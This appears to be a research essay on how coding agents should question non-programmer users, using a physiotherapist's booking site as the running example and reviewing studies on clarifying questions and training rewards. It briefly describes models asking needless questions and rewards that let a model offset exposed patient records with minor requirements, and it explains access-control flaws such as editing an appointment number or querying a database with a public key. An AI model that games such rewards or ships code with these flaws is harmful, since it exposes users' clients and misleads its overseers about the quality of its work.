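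Both companies' rules are close to the formula's recommendations, with extra caution about irreversible actions. OpenAI gives more weight to what the user has agreed to, and Anthropic to the time lost by waiting. For a non-programmer, Anthropic's approach seems more practical, because implicit agreement means little when the physiotherapist doesn't know what the agent is deciding. But published rules only state what the companies intend, and in UnderSpecBench the stakes had little effect on how either company's models behaved, although Haiku 4.5 was released before Anthropic's constitution.

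### Building first or asking first

The case for building first is that an agent can produce a preview in minutes, and it will probably learn more from the physiotherapist's reaction to a real calendar than from her answers about an imaginary one. Questions at the start also come when she has thought least about the site. And as agents get faster, rework takes less time, so fewer questions are worth asking. If changing the cancellation rule took only 2 minutes in all, asking about it would lose her 0.3 minutes instead of saving her 9.5.

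But faster agents reduce only the agent's share of the rework. The physiotherapist still has to notice the mistake and write to her patients, which takes as long as before. Some early choices also become harder to change over time. If the site stores one patient per slot, adding a class of eight is easy while the calendar holds invented names, but riskier once it holds six months of real bookings. Building first also depends on her seeing what is wrong, and she can't see mistakes in access rules. She may grow attached to the first version and stop considering alternatives, as Zowghi and Coulin warn about prototypes.

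Building first is still the better default for anything she can see, as long as the site uses made-up patients and is not public. The agent might start with two questions, whether she ever treats several people at once and who else works at the practice, because the answers affect how it stores every booking. It can ask about cancellations later, while she is trying out the booking page, when the question makes more sense to her and a change is still quick. It should settle anything her patients will rely on before any of them log in.

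## Questions a non-programmer can answer

A question about cancellations is worth the physiotherapist's time only if she can realistically know the answer and give it. The wording matters as much as the topic. She can answer "How late can a patient cancel without paying?" but not "Which cancellation policy should the booking endpoint enforce?", even though both questions are about the same rule.

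### What makes a question answerable

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which missing information a coding agent most needs and how it should ask for it. They sorted the information missing from vague bug reports into six categories, such as error messages and the steps that trigger the bug. They then had GPT-5 rewrite complete reports from SWE-bench Verified to leave out one to three of these categories, and a coding agent tried to fix the bugs without asking questions. In a sample of 700 cases, the agent succeeded 23.7% of the time with the shortened reports and 43.8% with the complete ones.

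To compare the categories, the researchers calculated Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among the things that contributed to it. Error information got the most credit (0.18), followed by details of how to implement the fix (0.10). A description of what the software should do instead came fifth of the six (0.06). The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this ranking is tentative. An error message often shows where in the code the fault is, which probably saves the agent a long search.

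The order would mislead an agent building a booking site from scratch, because there is no error message yet and the agent mostly lacks a description of what the software should do. The finding becomes useful after launch. If the physiotherapist writes "booking is broken", the agent should first ask what appeared on the screen.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about 500 shortened reports, and found four traits that distinguished the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones. The table pairs their examples with similar questions for the physiotherapist.

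| An answerable question asks for | Answerable | Unanswerable | For the physiotherapist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something the user can share | "Share the stack trace" (the program's record of where it failed) | "What is the middleware execution order?" | "Can you upload a blank intake form?" |
| A precise value | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" | "How many minutes does a first visit take?" |
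| A small piece of information | "Provide a 10-line script demonstrating this" | "Describe your entire architecture" | "What did you ask the last patient who rang?" |
| Something the user can do or observe | Run the tests and share the output | "What would happen if you refactored?" | "Log in as the test patient. Whose appointments do you see?" |

In this study, GPT-5 labelled a question "answerable" if the complete report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. This is a proxy for what a user knows, and programmers wrote the reports, so a request for a ten-line script counts as answerable. The physiotherapist could not answer any of the four questions in the "answerable" column. She does know why she asked after Mr Novak's shoulder, but a question about it would count as unanswerable because she never wrote the reason down. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that real users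 may know more or less than the report contains.

The traits are also only tendencies, and their effects are small. They still seem likely to apply to non-programmers, because none of them depends on technical knowledge, even though the examples do.

### Four ways to ask about a late cancellation

An agent can put the same matter to the physiotherapist in several forms, and each requires something different from her.

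| Form | How the agent might ask | What she has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What happens when patients cancel late?" | Recall her rule, put it into words and think of the exceptions |
| Choice between consequences | "If a patient cancels on the day, should they pay the full fee, half of it or nothing?" | Compare the options, and notice if her own rule is missing |
| Concrete example | "Anna cancels at 9 for 10 o'clock: does she pay?" | Imagine one case and decide it |
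| Sketch or clickable prototype | A page where she cancels Anna's appointment and sees the message Anna would get | Try it out, and notice what is wrong |

The open question can bring out something the agent had not thought of, such as a rule that ill patients never pay, but it leaves the user with the most work. The concrete example is much easier to answer, but the agent cannot work out where the limit lies from "yes, Anna pays". It would need to ask about someone who cancels the evening before, and perhaps about someone who cancels at 9 because of a fever.

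A sketch is enough to show the layout of a page. A clickable prototype can also show how a patient would experience a rule, but the physiotherapist will see the late fee only if she happens to try a late cancellation. The agent should therefore tell her which case to try instead of asking whether she likes the page.

Some evidence on these forms comes from *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023). Its 388 participants came from an online panel and, for one task, also from computer science courses. The topics were which articles people would read, when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, and which e-mail addresses a program should accept. For five minutes, GPT-4 asked some participants open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and had others judge concrete cases it had invented. Another group wrote down what they wanted without being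 questioned. GPT-4 then used each person's responses to predict their decisions in new cases.

People's answers to GPT-4's questions were often more informative than the descriptions they wrote on their own. People also said that answering took less effort and that the questions raised things they had not considered. An agent that needs more detail from the physiotherapist should therefore ask her a specific question instead of telling her to write a better prompt. But the tasks mostly concerned taste and moral judgement, and only the e-mail task resembled specifying software.

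### Choosing an answer and producing one

Older research on "programming by example" offers a way to find good concrete questions. The user gives the system one or two examples of the result she wants, and it looks for programs that would produce them. Many programs usually fit, so the system has to find out which one she means.

*User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool that extracts data from text and asks questions where programs that fit the user's examples disagree. If a user wants the authors in a bibliography, she highlights a couple of names, and the tool might then ask whether to highlight "D. Richards", "C. D. Richards" or nothing. When she moves the mouse over an option, the tool previews the result in her document.

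In a study with 29 people, participants made significantly fewer errors with these questions than when they could only highlight examples, and they took no longer. Another version of the tool described the program in English and let people replace parts of it. This also seemed to reduce errors, but only 13 people used the description, compared with 27 who used the questions. People may be more willing to choose between two results than to read a description of a program, even in their own language.

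All but one of these participants apparently had some programming experience. More than 50 other people quit before finishing the last task, so those who remained may have been unusually patient.

A newer tool called Socrates describes a situation and asks the user to choose from up to four outcomes. For example, if a table has several rows for the same person, should the result have one row per person, one per person and date, or one per original row? *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared these multiple-choice questions with ones that give an input and ask for the correct output. The 18 participants, all computer science students, answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and 64.1% of the others, in about the same time.

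Concrete examples can still be a good way to ask. Some of Socrates' questions describe an invented photograph of three people. Participants often overlooked something when the harder questions required them to produce a whole result, such as a complete table or a label for every relevant object in a photo. "Does Anna pay?" requires only one decision from the physiotherapist, who could easily overlook something if asked to fill in next week's calendar as it should look after twelve bookings.

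Socrates also has a rule for choosing among possible questions. In simplified form, each question gets the score

> share of candidate programs that the least helpful answer rules out − λ × complexity of the question

where λ sets how much simplicity matters. Suppose an agent has ten versions of the booking site, and for late cancellations five charge nothing, three charge half and two charge the full fee. The least helpful answer, "nothing", leaves five versions, so the question is certain to rule out at least half. If nine versions agreed and one differed, it might rule out only a tenth. For a non-programmer, λ should probably be high, because a question that would separate the versions perfectly is useless if she misunderstands it. The score also ignores how much harm a wrong version would do, so it can't replace the value of information.

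Programmers can use tests as questions in a similar way. A test gives a program an input and states the result it should produce. In Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, 15 programmers each had to find the correct program among five suggestions, if there was one. They did this for three tasks, with a different assistant each time:

- The first assistant simply showed the five programs, and participants were right 40% of the time.
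- The second showed two tests with proposed results and asked whether each was right. It then removed the programs that conflicted with the answers, and participants were right 84% of the time.
- The third showed the inputs of the same tests and asked for the results. Participants were right 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than with the first assistant.

Participants also reported less mental effort with the second and third assistants. Part of the improvement probably came from having fewer programs left to read, which would not help the physiotherapist, who reads none. But she can answer a test if the agent writes it as a question in her terms and includes a proposed result, such as "Anna cancels her 10 o'clock appointment at 9, and the site charges her €30. Is that right?"

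The same approach works for rules she cannot see in a preview. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026), users rated concrete scenarios instead of reading candidate access-control policies and other rules. This worked significantly better, and it could also reveal that users were unclear about what they wanted. An agent could ask the physiotherapist, "Your receptionist opens your notes on Mr Novak's knee. Should the site let her?" Her answer tells the agent what the rule should be, but not whether the finished site follows it.

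### Aporia: design decisions as questions

These systems mostly ask about one small program at a time. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to whole features. The user enters a goal, such as controlling who can see what on a website for conference papers, and the Aporia tool turns it into yes-or-no questions such as "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" Each question comes with reasons for and against, as well as links to the relevant code, and the user can add a comment to the answer. Aporia keeps the answers in a list the user can edit, and writes tests for each decision before it builds the feature.

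All 14 participants in the study could program and used AI agents at least a few times a week. Each did one task with Aporia and one with Claude Code, both running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, and nine said its questions raised points they had not thought of.

After each task, participants described from memory what their program did. With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared with 12.1% for Claude Code. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them open the papers. A physiotherapist could easily make the same mistake about who can open her patients' records.

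The result concerns how well people understood their programs, and does not show that the programs were better. The physiotherapist would also not understand links to code, but the list of decisions might suit her well. Participants rated the list 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness and the tests 3.3. Most of them did not always look at the tests, even though they could read code.

### Three technical questions, rewritten

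The agent should rewrite a technical question as one about the user's practice, then work out what the answer means for the software. Some information can be lost in the process.

The agent could replace "Is the e-mail address a unique identifier for patients?" with "Do any of your patients share an e-mail address, such as a married couple, or a parent who books for a child?" The answer still gives the agent what it needs to know for the database. It may also reveal a new requirement, that a parent with two children in treatment must be able to choose which one an appointment is for. Whether that parent may read a sixteen-year-old's notes needs a separate question and perhaps legal advice.

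**"After how long should a session expire?"** A session is the time someone stays logged in. The agent could instead ask, "Your receptionist goes to lunch for half an hour and leaves the computer on. Should she have to log in again when she gets back?" The physiotherapist can weigh the nuisance against the chance that a patient at the desk sees the screen. A yes doesn't give an exact limit, but the agent can then choose fifteen minutes. The answer covers only the reception computer, so the agent still has to choose a limit for patients on their own phones.

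Instead of asking a practitioner "What retention period applies to patient records?", the agent could ask, "Someone you last treated nine years ago rings about the same back pain. Would you want to look up the old notes?" She can answer this immediately, but she would be saying what she finds useful, not how long the practice must or may keep the records. If the agent set the retention period from her answer, it might break the law with her apparent approval. It should look up the legal limits, tell her to confirm them with her professional body, and use her preference only where the law leaves a choice.

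### How many questions at once

In early trials of Aporia, Kasibatla and colleagues found that showing many questions at once overwhelmed people, while showing too few left them waiting, so the team settled on five at a time. They also switched to yes-or-no questions with optional comments, because writing out every answer was too much work. Five may still be too many for someone who has to think through each question in unfamiliar terms.

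Asking more questions did not reliably help the agents. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that success levelled off as the number of questions grew, and a smaller share of the questions was answerable. A small model they trained to ask better questions did about as well with three questions per report as GPT-5 did with five.

The number of question marks can also understate the work needed to answer. In one "question", GPT-5 nano asked how the user produced a PDF, with which commands and in what order, and whether any custom scripts were involved. By combining questions like this, an agent could stay within a limit of three and still give the physiotherapist an hour's work.

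Even well-chosen questions cannot settle everything. Socrates took an average of four to six rounds to identify one small program among its candidates, and a booking site contains dozens of rules of that size. The agent can ask two or three unrelated questions together, but it should wait to ask any that depend on an earlier answer, such as how many places a class has.

The physiotherapist also needs a way to say "I don't know". Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential to let users skip a test, because one wrong answer makes their system discard every correct program. If she skips a question, the agent can choose a careful default.

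### When the options steer the answer

One task in the study by Fakhoury and colleagues was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. When the assistant proposed 0, everyone who saw the test agreed. When participants had to supply the answer themselves, half said 0 and half said 3. This suggests some people who agreed with 0 might have agreed with 3 if the assistant had proposed it.

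People sometimes reject a wrong proposal, as all the participants did when a test for another task had an obviously wrong result, but they don't do so reliably. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Brun and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are statements in code about what should be true when it runs. They judged correct assertions with 74% accuracy but incorrect ones with only 49%, about the same as guessing, and were similarly confident in both cases. Explanations in ordinary language did not help overall. Proposing an answer therefore makes a question easier, but also makes it easier to approve the agent's mistakes.

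Yes-or-no questions carry the same risk. One participant in the Aporia study admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them. Another would normally have said no to a limit of three reviewers per paper, but accepted it because the existing code already had one. Deferring to the existing code may have been sensible in an established project, but the code for the physiotherapist's site may contain only the agent's earlier guesses.

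A list of options can also leave out the right answer. The tool by Mayer and colleagues builds its options from the programs it ranks highest, so the intended result may not be among them, although users can still highlight their own example. Barnaby and colleagues made sure in their experiments that the intended program was always among the candidates, which nobody can guarantee for a real request. If the agent asks the physiotherapist to choose between twenty-minute and forty-minute appointments, neither option matches her real rule. An "It depends" option with space to explain would let her describe that rule.

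The agent does better to begin with an open question about something that happened, such as the last booking the physiotherapist took, and then offer choices to settle the details. For a rule that affects money or privacy, it can then test her choice with an awkward case. If she has chosen "free until the day before", the agent can ask whether Anna pays if she cancels an 8 a.m. appointment at 11 p.m. the night before. If the physiotherapist says yes, the option she picked was only the closest to her rule, and the agent still needs to find out the actual rule.

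## Training models to ask useful questions

Advice on how to word a question helps only if the agent asks one. In the Ambig-SWE experiments, Qwen3 Coder asked no questions even when researchers told it that asking was critical to success. Developers can change this behavior with further training, although ordinary training probably helped create it.

### Why models learn to answer at once

People usually rate a model's replies one at a time. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rewards a complete answer in a single turn, as if the first request contained every important detail. Suppose a rater compares two replies to the physiotherapist's request, one with a working calendar and one that asks whether she ever treats several people at once. The calendar looks more helpful because the rater never sees the better site that the question might lead to three messages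 later.

Training for coding tends to have the same effect. The model typically earns a reward when its program passes a set of tests written from a complete specification. Asking a question doesn't help the model, because the specification already contains the answer and there is often no user to reply. A model that fills every gap with the usual solution and keeps going will do well in this training, and will then treat the physiotherapist's sentence the same way.

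Kim and colleagues saw this behaviour in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, when it helped simulated users who had only a vague idea of the story they wanted. In 91% of the three-reply sequences they analysed, the model kept producing or revising a single draft and never offered options or asked a question.

### The first remedies

In 2018, Rao and Daumé ranked questions by how useful their answers were likely to be. Several methods from 2024 and 2025 use this idea to train language models to ask questions. In STaR-GATE (2024), a model practised on simulated conversations. According to Pranav M R and colleagues, the researchers then trained the model on the conversations that made a good final answer more likely. Zhang, Knox and Choi simulated several users who each meant something different by the same ambiguous question. They then trained a model to prefer the clarifying question that best helped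 it give each user the right answer.

Action-based contrastive self-training, also from 2024, trains the model on pairs of good and bad replies to teach it when to ask and when to answer. CollabLLM (2025) simulates how a conversation would continue after a reply and rewards the reply based on the results of that simulated conversation. The reward combines task success, efficiency and how engaging the conversation is.

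These methods made asking questions worthwhile by rewarding the final result, but that reward gives little indication of which question helped. Two methods from 2026 more directly reward the questions or the information they bring in.

### CLARITI: four checks on each set of questions

Vijayvargiya and colleagues studied which missing information matters and which questions users can answer, then used their findings to train CLARITI. The model is small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters. It reads a vague bug report and writes questions, and a separate coding agent receives the answers and attempts the fix.

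Another model created training examples for Qwen3-8B by removing details from real bug reports and writing questions about what was missing. Qwen3-8B first learned to imitate 3,000 of these examples, but afterward it asked about details that the report already contained and reused the same generic questions.

Reinforcement learning on another 1,000 reports was meant to correct this. The model wrote eight sets of questions for each report, a larger model scored them, and training made the model more likely to write sets like those that scored above the average of the eight. This technique is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and most of the recent methods use some version of it.

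The researchers scored the questions directly, in four stages, rather than by whether the coding agent then fixed the bug. Scoring by bug fixes would have required running the agent, for up to 30 steps, on every set of questions, and a failure would not have shown which question caused it.

| Stage | Score | Habit it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | 1 minus the share of questions that the vague report already answers | Asking for an error code that the report states |
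| Diversity | 1 minus the share that resemble other questions in the set or recent questions about other reports | Asking every user for software versions |
| Answerability | The share whose answers appear in the full report | Asking about inner workings that the user cannot observe |
| Relevance | The average weight of the kinds of information requested | Asking about details that seldom help with a fix |

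The final reward is the average of the four scores. A set of questions that scores below 0.5 on non-redundancy or diversity earns nothing from the later stages. The order matters because the full report also answers any question that the vague report answers. Without the first check, the model could raise its answerability score by asking for information already in the vague report.

The relevance weights are the Shapley values from the earlier analysis, rescaled to sum to 1. A question about the error therefore counts more than three times as much as one about what the software should do.

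Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested the result on 250 shortened reports from projects not in the training data. GPT-5 played the user and had access to each full report.

| Who asked the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

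CLARITI led GPT-5 by three bugs out of 250, so the two were roughly level. More importantly, CLARITI needed 41% fewer questions. About 37% of the questions from each counted as answerable, but 26% of CLARITI's questions were about the error, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

One bug report described unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the right and wrong output, a small example and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were written into an intermediate file or came from the typesetting program's spacing, which few bug reporters could answer. In another case, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions and CLARITI asked nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think CLARITI's restraint is a by-product of the reward rather than a rule the model learned.

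The researchers also trained versions with some stages removed. With imitation alone, the agent fixed 24.2% of the bugs, hardly more than when it asked nothing. It fixed 32.0% without the relevance stage and 24.4% without the answerability stage. The researchers conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's instructions with useless text. That explanation seems incomplete, because removing the answerability stage lowered the share of answerable questions only from 37% to 34%. GPT-5 nano's share was also 34%, yet the agent fixed 29.6% of the bugs with its questions. Some of the drop may come from chance differences between training runs.

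CLARITI would serve the physiotherapist badly because its current weights suit bug reports, not new applications. Developers could keep the method but recalculate the weights. They would take complete specifications of small applications, remove one kind of requirement at a time, and measure which omissions do the most damage. Their tests would need to cover more than what is visible on the screen, or the privacy of her patients' records would get a weight near zero.

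### Rewarding the information that an agent recovers

Pranav M R and colleagues start from a complete description, hide part of it, and reward the assistant for getting it back. Their experiments, published in October 2026, concern images, not software. The user wants a particular picture, and the assistant has to write a description of it for an image generator. Nobody has shown that the trained model would ask better questions about a program, but the procedure could in principle start from any complete specification:

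1. A model splits a detailed description of a photograph into at least 20 separate details. It gives each one a weight between 0 and 1 for its importance, and a yes-or-no check such as "Is the background a blue sky?"
2. The system hides between 1 and 15 details, choosing important ones more often, and a model rewrites the rest as an ordinary request.
3. The assistant, which sees only the request, asks one question at a time. A simulated user with the full description answers what the assistant asks and is told to volunteer nothing.
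4. The assistant writes its final description, and a judge model checks which of the hidden details are in it.

The reward is the recovered utility:

> *u* = Σ *wᵢ* *χᵢ* ÷ Σ *wᵢ*

Both sums run over the hidden details. The weight of detail *i* is *wᵢ*, and *χᵢ* is 1 if the final description contains that detail and 0 otherwise.

One of the photographs shows a caution sign. Suppose the system hides four details: the sign has a black horse and buggy (weight 0.9), they face right (0.7), the sky is blue (0.7), and there is a tree (0.5). If the assistant finds out about the horse and buggy and the sky but misses the other two details, it earns (0.9 + 0.7) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.5) = 1.6 ÷ 2.8, or about 0.57. With equal weights, it would earn 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.

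The researchers trained with equal weights and report that this did not change how the assistants ranked, but in software it would. A booking site that met 19 of 20 hidden requirements but exposed every patient's records would score 0.95 with equal weights. Giving privacy more weight would lower that score, but a model could still make up for the exposed records by meeting enough minor requirements.

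During training, Qwen3-8B made 32 attempts at each request and learned from those that scored above the group's average. If all 32 descriptions included a detail anyone would guess, such as a blue sky, that detail gave none of them an advantage. Training therefore favoured questions whose answers gave the model details it could not have guessed.

With simulated users, the untrained model recovered 28% of the hidden details and the trained model recovered 78%, using the same number of questions. When neither could ask questions, they recovered 15% and 14%, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

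Pranav M R and colleagues also trained a version with a simulated user who could lose patience. If the assistant may ask up to *B* questions, the chance that this user answers no more than *b* of them is (*b* ÷ *B*)^1.5. With a limit of 10, for example, the chance that the user answers five or fewer is 35%. The researchers expected this to teach the model to ask its most valuable questions first, but it did not seem to. With impatient users, the version trained on them recovered 66% of the details, and the version trained on patient users recovered 69%.

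Neither version learned when to stop asking questions, which is unsurprising because the number of questions was always fixed in training. When allowed to choose the number, both asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when it was fixed.

### The study with 76 people

The researchers then tested the patient-trained model with people in a preregistered study (they had published the plan beforehand). Each of the 76 participants tried to recreate six photographs, three with the trained model and three with the untrained one, for a total of 456 sessions. In each session, participants wrote their own request and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they wanted. The system then generated a single image.

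With the trained model, people answered 2.8 questions per session instead of 4.9 and finished in 7.3 minutes instead of 8.9. The questions also raised the final image's computed similarity to the photograph by 0.016 instead of 0.009, on a scale where 1 means identical. Both improvements were small, and the researchers acknowledge that a higher score does not show that people were more satisfied.

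The conversations did not contain fewer words. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. The model asked fewer yes-or-no questions and more questions like "What specific details should be included in the background?" These were probably an efficient way to earn the reward, because 31% of the simulated user's answers to the trained model revealed two or more hidden details.

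Participants could answer open questions like this because they only had to describe a photograph that stayed on the screen. A physiotherapist who is asked "What specific details should be included in the cancellation policy?" has nothing to look at while answering.

### Rewarding questions that a judge likes

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward that did not depend on the outcome. The training data was 25,000 invented conversations about things like hotel and restaurant bookings, each with an ambiguity that only a question could resolve. The model earned part of the reward for putting its private reasoning and its question to the user in separately marked sections. The rest came from a language model that judged the question, for instance on whether it addressed the missing information and was specific enough.

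The trained model completed 46% of bookings, up from 26%, and conversations shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model from 2025, completed 44%. A simpler method also reached 46% by training the model on pairs of conversations, one that succeeded with a question and one that failed without it, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning caused the improvement.

The study used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the training conversations, play the user and judge the questions, so the trained model may partly have learned Claude's preferences. The training and test also drew on the same collection of dialogues. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward has no penalty for unnecessary questions. The format score favours asking, since a reply gets full marks only if it contains a question. Where many requests are already clear, a model trained this way could annoy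 users with needless questions.

### Users who leave things out

The simulated users in most of this work are polite and thorough. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when users are less forthcoming. They gave each sentence of a cooperative simulated customer's replies a 20% or 40% chance of being replaced with a marker meaning that the agent could not hear it. The customer still knew everything and believed it had said everything.

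This made every model perform worse. A version of Qwen3.5-4B trained with the full replies completed 86% of bookings when it received full replies and 75% when 40% of the sentences were missing. A version trained with 40% of the sentences missing did no better, also completing 75%. Training with a mix of easy and hard customers, or with gradually harder ones, brought no improvement larger than the usual variation between training runs.

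Getting the agent to ask more did not help either, because it did not recognise which gap mattered. When told that customers' replies might be incomplete, it asked five times as often after a gap, but success barely changed. The researchers then took 150 conversations at the point where a needed detail had gone missing. Restoring the lost reply raised success by 11 points. Asking the customer once to repeat it at that point achieved 41% of this gain (25% in the cases that passed a later check), while asking after every gap achieved only 12%.

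Bao and colleagues traced part of the problem to how training assigns credit. Standard GRPO gives every turn of a conversation the same credit, so when a booking succeeds, a pointless repeated search gets as much credit as the question that kept the booking from failing. Their method, STAGPO, has the agent write a short private note before each action about what the task needs, what is missing and how it is trying to get it. Training then compares turns from different attempts when their notes describe the same situation, and gives more credit to the turns that led to better results.

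With 40% of sentences missing, this raised success on bookings from 75% to 82% for the 4B model, and from 72% to 77% for a smaller one. The notes alone did not help. The smaller model completed 60% of bookings when it wrote notes but trained with ordinary GRPO. The gains were less clear on online retail tasks, and the researchers trained several of the models only once.

A coding agent could use such notes for a booking site, for example "needs appointment lengths; has them for existing patients; not yet for new problems". But the agent in these experiments could see where a sentence was missing, while nothing in the physiotherapist's request marks where she should have mentioned her patients' privacy.

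### The user who knows everything

Even Bao's difficult customers know the complete answer, as do the simulated users in CLARITI, in SpeakRL and in the image experiments. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) makes this assumption explicit by beginning its instructions to the simulated user with "You know what you meant". Some simulated users know even more than a real user would. In an example from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), a real person complains that a display is "not updating", while the simulated user names the function calls to correct.

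Training on simulated users who can look up the complete specification could teach a coding agent to ask the wrong questions. Suppose the specification of a booking site includes row-level security, a database setting that limits which records each person can read. If the agent asks "Do you need row-level security?", the simulated user looks it up and says yes, but the real physiotherapist would have to guess. CLARITI's reward would still count the question as answerable, and the recovered-utility reward would count the detail as recovered.

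Kim and colleagues tested the assumption directly with simulated users who have not yet worked out what they want. Each user has a tree of wishes that runs from vague to specific, such as from "an animal" to "a pet" to "a cat", and can talk only about the wishes it has already discovered. It discovers the next one when the model asks about that wish or shows something that satisfies it, and sometimes after seeing several options that come close. A user that has discovered only "a pet" will answer "What kind of pet?" vaguely, but may discover that it wants a cat when the model shows it a story about one.

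CollabLLM, which was trained mainly to ask clarifying questions, did slightly worse with these users than its base model on all three tasks (creative writing, technical writing and drawing). A model can therefore get better at questioning people who know the answer without improving with people who don't.

Kim and colleagues' method, DiscoverLLM, rewards a reply for each new wish that the user discovers and deducts a little if the reply is too long. Models trained this way learned to alternate between offering several options and refining one of them. They generally helped simulated users discover around 10% more than the best alternative did, though not on every task. The improvement with real people was less convincing. In one study, 75 people in three groups each wrote a story, poem or essay. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at 8 or more out of 10, compared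 with 80% for the untrained model, which is a difference of one person if the groups were of equal size.

This approach suits the parts of a booking site that the physiotherapist can see. If she wants the home page to be "friendlier", the agent will probably learn more by showing her three sample pages than by asking about style. But Kim's simulated users always recognise the right thing when it appears, whereas nothing on the page would help the physiotherapist recognise a missing access rule.

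Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, come closest to her situation. Simulated non-experts who want a website make a series of small decisions by choosing or ranking options, and may answer that they do not know or do not care. The system turns these choices into a requirements document. With GPT-5, the documents met 67% of the requirements of a real website, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. Zhou and colleagues report that such feedback can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. However, the simulated user worked from the full list of requirements, and the researchers had left low-level technical details off that list to make it more like a non-expert's. A score based on that list would miss some things she cannot supply.

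### What the reward would need

To train a model to question users who may not know the answer, the training system would have to separate what the software needs from what the user knows. The simulated physiotherapist would be given only part of the specification. She could state some of that part, such as her cancellation rule, but would recognise the rest of it only on seeing it. Only the training system would have the remainder of the specification. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) is a starting point because it gives each simulated user a level of expertise and lists of concepts they do and do not know. The lists matter more than the level here, because the physiotherapist knows a lot about appointments but little about databases.

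A simulated user should also sometimes answer questions she does not understand. The simulated users in these experiments tend to call such questions irrelevant or say they cannot answer, which gives the agent a clear signal that it asked the wrong thing. A real person may just say yes. An agent trained only with truthful users has no reason to learn to doubt an answer.

The reward would then have to depend on how well the finished software meets its requirements, including those the user never knew about. Suppose a booking site has eight requirements. The physiotherapist knows five of them, and the other three concern access to records, double bookings and the storage of health data. One possible reward, with invented numbers, is zero if the site fails any of those three. Otherwise it is the share of her five that the site meets, minus 0.02 for each question the agent asks that she can answer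 and 0.1 for each one she cannot.

| What the agent does | Share of all eight met | Stricter reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks five questions she can answer, meets all her requirements, forgets the access check | 0.875 | 0 |
| Asks three questions she can answer, meets four of her requirements and the other three | 0.875 | 0.74 |
| Does the same, but also asks her two questions about databases | 0.875 | 0.54 |

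A reward based only on the share of requirements met would be the same for all three agents. The stricter reward is highest for the agent that asks her about her practice and handles the rest without asking.

None of the methods above uses a reward like this, which would take a lot of computation because the system would have to build and test a site for every attempt. Vijayvargiya and colleagues avoided this by scoring questions directly. Quick checks on the questions could come first, so that only promising attempts get a full test. Someone would also have to list the requirements that users don't know about, since training cannot reward an agent for meeting a requirement that isn't listed. Researchers would have to find out from real physiotherapists what they do and don't know, because a language model playing one has learned a great deal about databases that a physiotherapist may not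 know.

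## Security flaws the user did not know to rule out

Any list of requirements that users don't know about should probably start with who can read the data, because software can do everything its owner asked and still let strangers read her customers' records.

### How a working site exposes its records

Suppose Mr Novak logs in to the booking site and opens his last appointment. The site shows the date and the physiotherapist's notes on his knee, and the page's address contains the appointment number, 412. If he changes the number to 413, his browser requests another patient's appointment. Unless the site checks that the appointment belongs to the person logged in, it will send him that patient's record.

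The log-in page does not prevent this, because it only establishes who Mr Novak is. Every part of the site that sends data must also check whether he is allowed to see it. Each patient sees links only to their own appointments, so the physiotherapist would have to edit the web address by hand to discover that a check is missing.

A stranger may be able to read an application's data without an account. Lovable most often connects its applications to Supabase, a database service. As KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) explains, these applications let a visitor's browser query the database directly, using a public key that anyone can find in the page's source code. Only the database's row-level security rules protect the data. If a rule is missing or too broad, anyone with the key can request the whole table.

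The international register of software vulnerabilities lists this flaw, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy of the entry, gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Until mid-April 2025, insufficient row-level security in sites that Lovable generated let strangers read or change any table. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (da Mota, 2026) reports that the flaw exposed user data in more than 170 applications. Lovable disputes the entry because each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. Those terms may be enforceable, but they make the physiotherapist responsible for protecting data when she has no means of doing so.

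### An audit of 200 live applications

Deng and colleagues carried out the largest careful audit of such software. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave in a project. They kept the applications in which AI had made the first version and at least 90% of all changes, by both number and lines of code. This left 9,041 applications, and they randomly chose 200 of those that were live.

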